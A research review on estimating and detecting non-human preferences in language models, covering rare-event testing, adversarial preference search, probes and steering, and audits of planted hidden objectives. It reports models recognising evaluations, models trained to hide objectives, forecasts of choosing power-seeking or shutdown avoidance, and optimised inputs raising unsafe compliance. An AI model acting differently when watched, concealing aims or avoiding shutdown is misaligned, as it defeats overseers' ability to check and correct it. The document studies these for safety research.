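When $t = t_0$, this is one half. If we count tests instead of hours, 3,000 clean tests give only an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean. (The calculation gives no weight to the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero. Someone with good reason to take that possibility seriously could be more confident.)

Testing three million contexts would require 60 million answers at 20 answers per context, the number that Mazeika and colleagues used for each pair of outcomes. A person who spent one minute judging each context would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

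### How the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the contexts where people will use the model, and that someone can reliably tell whether a preference is non-human. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that such assumptions are much harder to justify for language models than for traditional software.

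Suppose a team writes 30 dilemmas and rewords each of them 100 times. If the model treats all the versions of a dilemma alike, the team has in effect run 30 tests rather than 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. But the team can't assume the model will do this. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted a Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The effective number of tests is between 30 and 3,000, and the team would have to estimate it.

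The second assumption fails if the mix of contexts in testing differs from the mix in real use. In an example from Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, we would expect it to answer about 87% correctly. If those proportions were reversed, we would expect about 59%. Likewise, a bound on the rate of non-human preferences can hold for one group of users but not for another.

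A model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish real conversations from evaluations. For every type of standard evaluation, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as evaluations, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves differently when tested could therefore do so in nearly all of these evaluations.

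The bound depends on the quality of the judge as well as the number of tests. If the judge notices a fraction $s$ of the non-human preferences that appear, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. Missing half of them doubles the bound, and if the judge never recognises a certain kind, no number of tests can bound how often that kind appears. If the judge also wrongly flags one answer in a thousand, three million tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms that someone has to investigate.

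The judge also needs data on what people would choose in the same contexts, which many studies lack. A team could save time by using another language model as the judge, but that model might share the preference and fail to flag it. Adding more judges of the same kind would not solve this because, as Zhao notes, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

Even a good sample with a good judge covers only the version that the team tested. Developers regularly change a model's weights, hidden instructions and tools. A single line of instructions reversed GPT-4o's preference for itself over its competitors, so a model that passed its tests before such a change may not pass them afterwards.

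### Contexts that the sample never reaches

Suppose that a team's sampling reaches a share $a$ of the contexts in which people use a model, and never reaches the rest. The overall rate of non-human preferences is then

$$p = a\,p_{\text{reached}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{unreached}}.$$

Clean tests lower the upper bound on $p_{\text{reached}}$ but give no direct evidence about $p_{\text{unreached}}$, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the team's method covers 99% of conversations but leaves out, for example, all those in Welsh and a few other languages, the overall rate could still be 1% after any number of clean tests, or ten million cases in a billion conversations.

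The claim that a model has no non-human preference in any context is stronger still, because it includes contexts that ordinary users never create. The rate weights each context by how often it occurs, so these contexts don't affect it. A model could therefore have thousands of non-human preferences while the rate stayed close to zero.

Traditional software can contain many faults and still rarely fail. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. A company that wants a reliable product should therefore fix the single fault first, but it would have to find the other hundred as well before it could claim that the product has no faults.

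Someone could also deliberately give a model a preference that is hard to trigger. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

### The same limits in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than $10^{-9}$. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for one failure would be 114 years.

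The requirement is strict because even a very low failure rate adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system fails at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft contains several such systems, so the total risk is higher.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could extrapolate a program's reliability from its improvement as they repair it. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

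A developer's past success is limited evidence too. If a method has produced $n$ successful products out of $n$, and we began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will succeed at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If a company had somehow established that its five previous models had no non-human preferences, the probability that its next model also had none would be 6/7, or about 86%. This figure also assumes that the new model is similar enough to the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software, let alone for language models.

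In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and observed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. The main doubts were now about other things, such as whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the procedure for recognising failures can be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and what people already know about similar systems.

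Much the same is true of language models. Researchers can run many copies of a model at once, so establishing a bound of one in a million takes a lot of compute but is feasible. It is harder to make the tests representative and to judge the answers well.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

A test can be informative even if nothing goes wrong, because it can measure how likely a failure was. A model that refuses a dangerous request 100 times may have a 0.01% chance of complying each time, or a 2% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured these probabilities and used the highest ones to forecast what would happen with many more prompts.

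Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of bad behavior that a prompt must exceed to be among the riskiest $1/n$ of all prompts. It is roughly the highest probability we should expect in a sample of $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ often falls approximately as a power of $n$. Suppose that $Q$ is 0.03% for 100 prompts and 1.8% for 1,000, so that $-\ln Q$ falls from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, $Q$ will be about 14% for 10,000 prompts and 37% for 100,000. A developer could then predict that a larger set would contain high-risk prompts, even from a sample in which the model almost always behaved well.

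When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also studied choices closer to preferences by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions under many different instructions about its job and personality. One option in each question involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that option under any of the instructions were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the smaller sample had made the option more likely than not.

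This is encouraging evidence that researchers can sometimes predict choices in untested contexts. But the new contexts came from the same source as the old ones, and there were at most a thousand times as many. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for and assumed its probability rose in a regular way towards the extreme. Littlewood and Strigini warned against assuming continuity in software, because specific combinations of events cause its failures. If a model has a non-human preference only when a particular phrase appears, its choices without the phrase may show no sign of it.

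Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict a new model's behaviour in real use by having it write the next reply in conversations people had had with an earlier model. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates were closely correlated ($r = 0.91$ on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of their large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

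Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from real use, and found none. This let them rule out new kinds that occur in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a bound almost seven times lower. Their bound is higher because they assumed only that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. In a billion replies, a kind of misbehaviour just below their threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times.

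Other methods make rare events more common in testing and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on the questions a model is most likely to get wrong, and estimates error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses altered versions of a model that are more likely to produce harmful output. For a given prompt, it can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The same number of ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful output.

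*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those with the longest answers, search for more prompts whose answers are at least as long, and repeat. If each of four steps keeps a tenth of the prompts, the final group represents one prompt in 10,000. The method worked on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the probabilities apply only to the researchers' artificial prompts, and they changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts differently. The method also needs a score that rises as the model approaches the behaviour of interest. A computer can easily count the words in an answer, but it is hard to see what it could count to measure how close a choice is to being non-human.

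### Mathematical proof

A proof can cover a set of inputs without testing them one at a time. Suppose an artificial neuron computes $y = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$. If $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2x_1$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, so $y$ must be between 0.5 and 1.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. Software can carry such ranges through an entire network and may be able to prove, for example, that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter the label the network gives it.

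The ranges become less informative in large networks. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two terms of $x - x$ separately will compute a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer. An exact method can avoid them by handling each combination of on and off neurons separately, but 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good software can skip most of these, and it has verified useful properties of small networks, such as experimental ones that help aircraft avoid collisions. Leading language models are far larger, and the proofs that work for bigger networks usually cover only small regions around particular inputs.

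More computing power would not tell us what to prove. To show that a model has no non-human preferences, we would need to prove something like

$$P(x, y, y') \in H(x, y, y') \quad \text{for every context } x \text{ and all options } y, y',$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model chooses $y$ over $y'$, and $H$ is the range found among people who face the same choice. Nobody can write down $H$ for every context, because nobody has tested people in every context either. Some contexts have no clear human equivalent, such as one that tells the model it is a different company's chatbot.

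It is also unclear how to define the options formally. "Saving a life" is easy to understand but has no formal definition in terms of tokens. A team could train a second network to recognise texts about saving lives, and prove that the model chooses whatever this network recognises. But whenever the second network misclassified a text, the proof would be about the wrong option. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty for ordinary software, since a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real world. Proofs can also contain errors, and in 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often supposedly proven properties turn out to be false.

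Some narrower properties are much easier to specify. One example is that the model makes the same choice when the two options swap places. Specifying this requires no human data and no definition of a life. If someone proved it for a language model, the result would hold in every context covered by the proof, including untested ones. But it would not show that the model's preferences are human-like, because a model that always preferred a piece of text to a human life would also have this property.

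## Non-human preferences found by deliberate search

Researchers cannot test a model in every context, but they can search for the contexts in which its preferences are most extreme. A search starts with one input and repeatedly changes it in whatever way makes the model prefer it more. This can reach inputs that no practical random sample of ordinary use would include, and models have made some very odd choices when given such inputs. The search does not estimate how common a preference is.

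### Why search finds what sampling misses

To a model, an image is a long list of numbers. Researchers who have the model's weights can calculate how its preference for an image would change if each number rose slightly. Let $U(x)$ be the utility of image $x$, $g_i$ the rate at which it changes with the $i$-th of $d$ numbers, and $\delta_i$ a small change to that number. Then

$$U(x + \delta) \approx U(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i.$$

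A search gives every $\delta_i$ the same sign as $g_i$, so all the changes raise the utility. If the changes were random, most of them would cancel out. If all $d$ rates have the same size $g$ and each number changes by $\epsilon$, one step of the search raises the utility by $d\,\epsilon g$. A random step typically moves it by only about $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon g$, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so each step of the search moves the utility about 443 times as far as a typical random step.

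Text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't adjust it by tiny amounts. It has to swap tokens or train a program to write better candidates, and the results often look nothing like ordinary writing. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) measured how evenly such prompts use the vocabulary, on a scale where 1 means every token is equally common. Optimised prompts scored 0.90 and 0.93 in two settings, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for the original natural-language prompts. They also relied more on tokens that are rare in the training text. Such prompts are very unlikely to appear in a sample of real conversations.

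### Scoring every one-token answer

If there are few enough possibilities, researchers can check every one instead of searching. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A reward model is a separate network that developers use to train an assistant. It learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. It then takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number estimating how much people would like that reply. The assistant learns to write replies that score highly.

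An odd score from a reward model shows what training may have been pushing the assistant towards. The reward model's scores are not the preferences of the assistant, which is the model users talk to, and other parts of training also shape the assistant.

Christian and colleagues used ten publicly available reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

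In the smallest model, the best answer was "LOVE" in capitals, with a score of 4.56, followed by "felicity" with 4.47. The worst answers included "massacres" and "ransomware", but also "pathologist", which scored −9.25, barely better than "killers" at −9.31. A team choosing test words by hand might well have tried "killers", but probably not "pathologist".

The researchers also found systematically low scores for references to some groups of people, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suspect this is a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful replies. The models score replies rather than the things named in them, so a group's name may score low partly because it often appears in offensive answers. That would still be a serious fault, because the assistant learns from the score whatever its cause.

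Christian and colleagues scored every possible single-token answer to this prompt, so none can score higher than "LOVE" in the smallest model. A different prompt would require another complete run, and changing the question from positive to negative did alter how the models scored positive and negative words. There are far too many longer answers to check, so Christian and colleagues used an automated search, which can find answers with extreme scores but can't guarantee that it has found the most extreme.

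### Searching for what a model likes most

The Center for AI Safety applied the same idea to the preferences of language models in a study of 56 models. According to the philosopher Iwan Williams in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers gave a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both conversations, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then used these paired choices to fit a utility to each conversation.

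The researchers next searched for inputs with the highest possible utility. Richard Ren, a co-author of the study, told Gioino (*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, 2026) that the search used only the model's choices between two options. They generated text with reinforcement learning, rewarding passages that a model would choose over alternatives. One such passage, written for a Qwen model, describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose this kind of text over saving a human life. In other comparisons, according to the Center for AI Safety, models preferred a description of a cosy afternoon to curing cancer.

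The images began as random noise and still looked like noise to people at the end. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the study, describes a 500-step search for one image on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The image's utility started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near 4.5.

The images affected more than the choices used in the search. The model's rating of its own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and its answers to open questions became more positive. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall noticeably, so the images had not simply confused it.

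The researchers also tested whether a model would seek the images out. They offered four options, one leading to the optimised images and the others to images with lower utilities. The model was not told which option was which, and had to try each one once before choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models picked the option with the optimised images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. This is a revealed preference, because the model received the images it chose. The result partly addresses Iwan Williams's criticism of another of the study's experiments, that it tested whether models end conversations they dislike but not whether they seek more of what they like.

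A less certain comparison comes from the walk-through, which reports that a model ranked 30 images together with 644 descriptions of events and placed the optimised images above 97–100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". But according to Williams, the study did not test preferences between different media. The result would be striking if it is right, but reading the words "cancer is cured" is not the same as curing cancer, and a person might also enjoy a picture more than a sentence.

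The study also produced inputs that models avoid as strongly as possible, and it cautions against such research without strong support from the research community.

### A strange ranking in ordinary conversations

Some of the study's surprising results appeared without a search. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave its lowest utility to jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. They scored −1.63, compared with −1.34 for conversations with a user in crisis. The Center for AI Safety also reports that the model rated jailbreak attempts significantly worse than learning that a user was being physically abused.

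The question was which conversation had made the model happier or less sad, not which event was worse. Most people would say that abuse is far worse than an attempted trick. A nurse might agree and still find a manipulative caller more upsetting than a calm patient who describes an assault, because the nurse can at least help the patient. To show that Gemini's ranking falls outside the human range, researchers would need to ask people in similar jobs to rank the same conversations.

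Another explanation is that developers repeatedly train models to refuse jailbreaks, which may lower the rating of the whole conversation. Williams raises a related possibility about the finding that models able to end conversations more often ended those with low utilities. A model may have learned which requests are inappropriate, and this judgement could lead it both to end such a conversation and to report feeling sad about it. Gemini's ratings would then reflect which rules a conversation breaks. That would also fit its scores for helping with fraud (−1.13) and for writing low-quality web pages to attract search engines (−1.17), though it is odd that these two scores are so close.

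### Odd tastes or odd perception

The Center for AI Safety describes many of the models' preferences as "alien to human values", but its *New Research on AI Wellbeing* says only that they sometimes diverged from human ones. The milder wording seems closer to the evidence. The model probably understands the text it chooses, but its taste for that text may be human. No human shares its taste for the images, but it may not understand what it is choosing.

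The optimised text describes things that people love, but the model seems to value them strangely highly. People also often choose their own comfort over a stranger's life, for example when they take a holiday with money that could have paid for medicine. Few of them would say so if asked directly, as researchers asked the model, so the model may still be unusual.

The text also describes soft grass under bare feet. A language model has no body, so it may be choosing as a human character would. If it is playing a person who loves quiet afternoons, its preference should not be called "alien". Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, made a similar point to Gioino about the study as a whole, saying it remains unclear whether the models express actual feelings or represent what a helpful assistant would feel.

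Models describe some of the images as kittens or a woman holding a laughing baby. A model that likes an image because it sees a kitten may only be misperceiving the image, not showing a non-human preference. Each image also had little or no effect on models other than the one the researchers made it for. A photograph of a kitten should appeal to many models, so this suggests that each image exploits how one particular model perceives images.

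Misperception can't easily explain everything, however. The search found images with utilities well above that of the best natural image, but a model that mistook noise for a kitten should like the noise only about as much as a photograph of a kitten. The descriptions are also weak evidence of what the model sees, since some models confidently describe images that were never attached.

A third explanation is exaggeration, in which an artificial input sets off an ordinary response more strongly than anything in nature does. People, for example, like sweets that are sweeter than any fruit. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a computer model that predicts activity in the human brain. For a face-selective area, the model predicted a response to an image found by search that was about four times as strong as its response to a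 photograph of a face. The paper adds that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. Similarly, an optimised image might activate whatever usually makes a language model prefer kittens, without the model taking it for a kitten.

If this is right, being drawn to artificial inputs is a fairly human trait, even though people are not drawn to these particular images. We also know much less about people's most extreme preferences than about models'. Nobody can calculate how a person's liking for an image would change with each of its 196,608 numbers, so what we know of human tastes comes from ordinary life and slow trial and error. An equally powerful search on a person might find an image that looks like noise to everyone else.

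The Center for AI Safety argues that the search found a real underlying preference, because it targeted only the model's choices, yet the self-reports and the mood of the answers rose too. This is good evidence that the search did more than make the model say "A" instead of "B". Williams reports an average correlation of only 0.47 between choices and self-reports on ordinary conversations across 42 models, so a rise in one would not automatically bring an equal rise in the other. But the argument doesn't show what the preference is for, because a model that wrongly saw a basket of kittens in the image would also choose it, report being happy and write cheerful answers.

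### How to separate the explanations

A natural first test would be to tell the model that an image contains only noise. If the model then stopped choosing the image, it had probably been choosing it because the noise looked like kittens. If it kept choosing the image, the result would be less clear, because the noise might still look like kittens to it, just as people still see an optical illusion after someone has explained it.

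A better test would add a second search for noise that a model describes as kittens, in as much detail as before, but without trying to make the model prefer it. Researchers could then offer the model this image alongside an optimised one. If the model chose each about equally often, misperception would explain the preference well. If it strongly favoured the optimised image, something other than the apparent kittens would have to explain the difference, such as exaggeration or a liking for patterns that mean nothing to people.

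For text, researchers could reword or translate the passage while keeping the same scene. If the model still preferred the new version to saving a life, it would seem to value the scene described. If only the exact wording worked, the model would seem to be responding more to the words than to the scene. Researchers could also change who enjoys the pleasant afternoon in the passage. A model that chose the scene for itself but not for a stranger would look selfish, which is a familiar human trait.

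The repeated choices don't show how strongly the model prefers the optimised images. It gave up nothing by choosing them, so it could have favoured them even if its preference was slight. Requiring the model to give something up for the images, a trade-off like the one in Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, would show how strong the preference is.

### What one example can establish

For the Qwen models in the repeated-choice experiment, the images seem to be a counterexample to the claim that a model has no non-human preference in any context. These models reliably choose images that people see as noise, and a stable disposition to choose counts as a preference here even if it depends on a perceptual error. Someone who defines the options by what the model identifies in the image could reasonably disagree, since the models may then have only a human-like preference for kittens. The text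 is a weaker counterexample until someone compares the models' answers with people's.

A counterexample found in one model may not apply to another. The images mostly did not affect other models, and the Qwen models are much less capable than the best current models. A search on a newer model might find similar inputs, different ones or none.

We also can't infer from an example how often such preferences matter in ordinary use. The random noise that one search started from had a utility of about −2, so the model did not like noise in general, only a tiny and very unusual subset that users would almost never produce by accident. The ranking of jailbreak attempts concerns conversations that really occur, but it is also easier to explain in human terms. So far, the clearest cases of non-human preference come from very unusual inputs.

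Rare inputs can still matter if someone creates them on purpose. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that models complied somewhat more often with unsafe requests when researchers offered them the optimised images as a reward. The increase was usually no more than ten percentage points, and in most cases below five. An attacker would also have to make new images for each model. The risk is modest at present, but it could grow if models gained more freedom to choose what they look at.

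Strange extremes also matter more when selection is automatic. An assistant that recommends one of three restaurants will rarely encounter an option it ranks highly because of an oddity in its preferences. A system that generates millions of options and picks the one it ranks highest is itself searching, and may well find one. Training against a reward model has a similar effect, since it pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly for no good reason. The Center for AI Safety similarly concludes that blindly maximising what AI systems prefer is unlikely to produce outcomes people want.

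## What evidence from inside the model can add

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for evidence about its preferences inside the model as well as in its answers. They can record the numbers it computes as it makes a choice, change some of them, and see whether the choice changes.

### Why internal evidence could help

A model that always saves the larger group in English, French and Hindi might have learned a separate habit for each language. It might instead estimate how good each outcome is, in the same way in every language, and pick the better one. If researchers found a single internal quantity that drove the choice in all three languages, they would have some reason to expect the same choice in Welsh, which they would not have if the model had learned three separate habits.

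Let $E$ be an internal finding of this kind. The observed choices $D$ are equally likely under $H_1$ (human-like preferences everywhere) and $H_2$ (an exception in one untested context), so

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D, E)}{P(H_2 \mid D, E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1, D)}{P(E \mid H_2, D)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

If the finding is three times as likely under $H_1$, odds of 20 to 1 become 60 to 1.

The ratio may be close to one. A model that reverses its choice in Welsh needs a mechanism that recognises Welsh, but this mechanism may do nothing until Welsh text arrives. The model's internal activity in English would then look the same as in a model without the exception, so the equal-likelihood argument would apply to the activity as well as to the answers. The two models would still have different weights, but nobody can yet read the weights of a large model well enough to rule out every such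 mechanism.

### Reading a preference with a probe

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its layers. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that predicts something from these numbers. To predict utility, it can take the form

$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each of them a weight, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to match the utilities of some tasks as closely as possible, and then check the predictions on others.

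Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. They fitted utilities to these choices and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each request, using 4,000 of the tasks.

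On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The researchers then repeatedly trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. Predicting utilities for a left-out topic is a small version of the problem of untested contexts. The probe did this well, but all 14 topics came from the same collections of requests.

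A common criticism of probes is that they find whatever researchers train them to find. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, so a probe might correctly predict that a model likes mathematics just by detecting equations, even if the model never computed how much it liked anything.

Gilg and colleagues tested this by training a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well. They also changed what the model liked while keeping the tasks the same. In one experiment, they had the model adopt a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, which expressed either fascination with a subject or dislike of it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the first probe's score rose more for the task about that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks.

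Instructing the model to play an evil character produced the clearest change. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, inserted a reply that carried out each request, and applied the probe to the result. The table gives the average harmful score minus the average harmless score.

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
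| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, scores from Gemma's activations were higher for harm than for harmlessness, while scores from the text encoder were still lower for harm. A detector of harmful subject matter probably would not reverse like this. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the gap narrowed but harm still scored lower. The text encoder is also an imperfect control, because an instruction to lie reversed its scores for true and false statements.

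### Steering the choice

A probe could predict choices from a quantity that has no effect on them, much as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model runs and observing what it chooses.

Gilg and colleagues added $w$ to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. When the change was 6% of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the task with $w$ added about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

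This is strong evidence that changing the quantity can change Gemma's choices, but it does not show that Gemma's choices depend on this quantity alone. The researchers found other directions, at right angles to $w$, that also tracked preferences, and they do not claim that theirs is unique. The quantity also affects more than choices between tasks, since boosting it throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering did not shift Qwen's choices by a comparable amount, so for that model the probe has so far only predicted choices.

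### One direction under several personas

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether different personas use the same internal quantity. They applied the probe trained on the default assistant to six other personas, including a mathematician, a strategist and the evil character. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's own utilities at +0.24. If the probe had only detected what the assistant likes, that figure should have been no higher than −0.15, the correlation between the two personas' utilities. Steering with the same direction also changed every persona's choices, raising the rate at which they chose the boosted task from about 5% to 95% on average.

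The personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanism behind preferences, but have quite different preferences. Researchers may reasonably expect a new persona's choices to follow the quantity the probe measures, at least in part, but they do not know in advance which options will score highly. To find out, they have to give the model the new context and read the activations. This takes little compute, since the probe can score a task after the model has processed it once, but there are far too many contexts to test them all.

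The predictions are also much less accurate for some personas than for others. For the evil persona, the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in utilities. A probe trained on Qwen's default assistant predicted almost nothing about a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and a probe trained on the sadist did no better on the assistant. Fine-tuning does not always break the probe, since in a small Llama model the assistant's probe still worked on 11 versions fine-tuned to have particular characters. The sadist result is still worrying, because a probe trained on the ordinary assistant would be least useful if training had produced a model with very different preferences.

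It is still an open question whether a single agent lies behind all the personas. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences that persisted across the personas and found no clear sign of such a set.

### Audits with planted preferences

Researchers can train a hidden preference into a model and ask investigators who do not know what it is to look for it. The share of investigations that find it is an estimate of detection power, the probability that a test finds such a preference if there is one.

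In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic-led study from 2025, four teams of people carried out an audit of this kind. The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal this aim. Three of the teams discovered it. One method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, which researchers can label. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and all four were looking for the same hidden aim.

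Automated investigators make much larger experiments possible. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

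| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many generated prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many generated openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's activations. Tools that used activations helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most robustly not to confess, they made the investigator slightly less successful than it was with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

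These averages hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely noticed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator could have the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found this favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. Repeating an investigation with the wrong tool may therefore add very little.

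The success rates also do not directly measure how well an investigator would find non-human preferences. Most of the hidden behaviours, such as flattery and political loyalty, are familiar human ones. A stranger preference might be easier to notice, or the investigator might never think to look for it. In a real audit, nobody would tell the investigator which of the ten guesses was right, or whether there was anything to find.

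### Whether planted preferences are easier to find

Training a preference into a finished model may leave unusually clear traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. The researchers trained each quirk into small models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that all versions showed the quirk about equally often. Tools that read or steer activations still did much better on some versions than on others.

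One of the seven ways was more realistic because the researchers mixed the quirk into the data for a normal stage of post-training instead of adding it at the end. This often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in models trained on another quirky model's conversations.

A more direct test is to try the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model search thousands of responses for unexpected behaviour and then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b".

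The researchers then asked a language model to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation, either alone or with one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. All three tools had worked in earlier audits of planted behaviour, but none improved the predictions here. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools worked on planted behaviour because a planted quirk shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of natural behaviour is usually a detail of the prompt, so it does not stand out. The tools often picked up both the detail and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

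The study leaves open whether internal evidence is useful outside audits. Its rules excluded steering and other interventions because these would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. Many of the behaviours were also mistakes or quirks of style rather than preferences.

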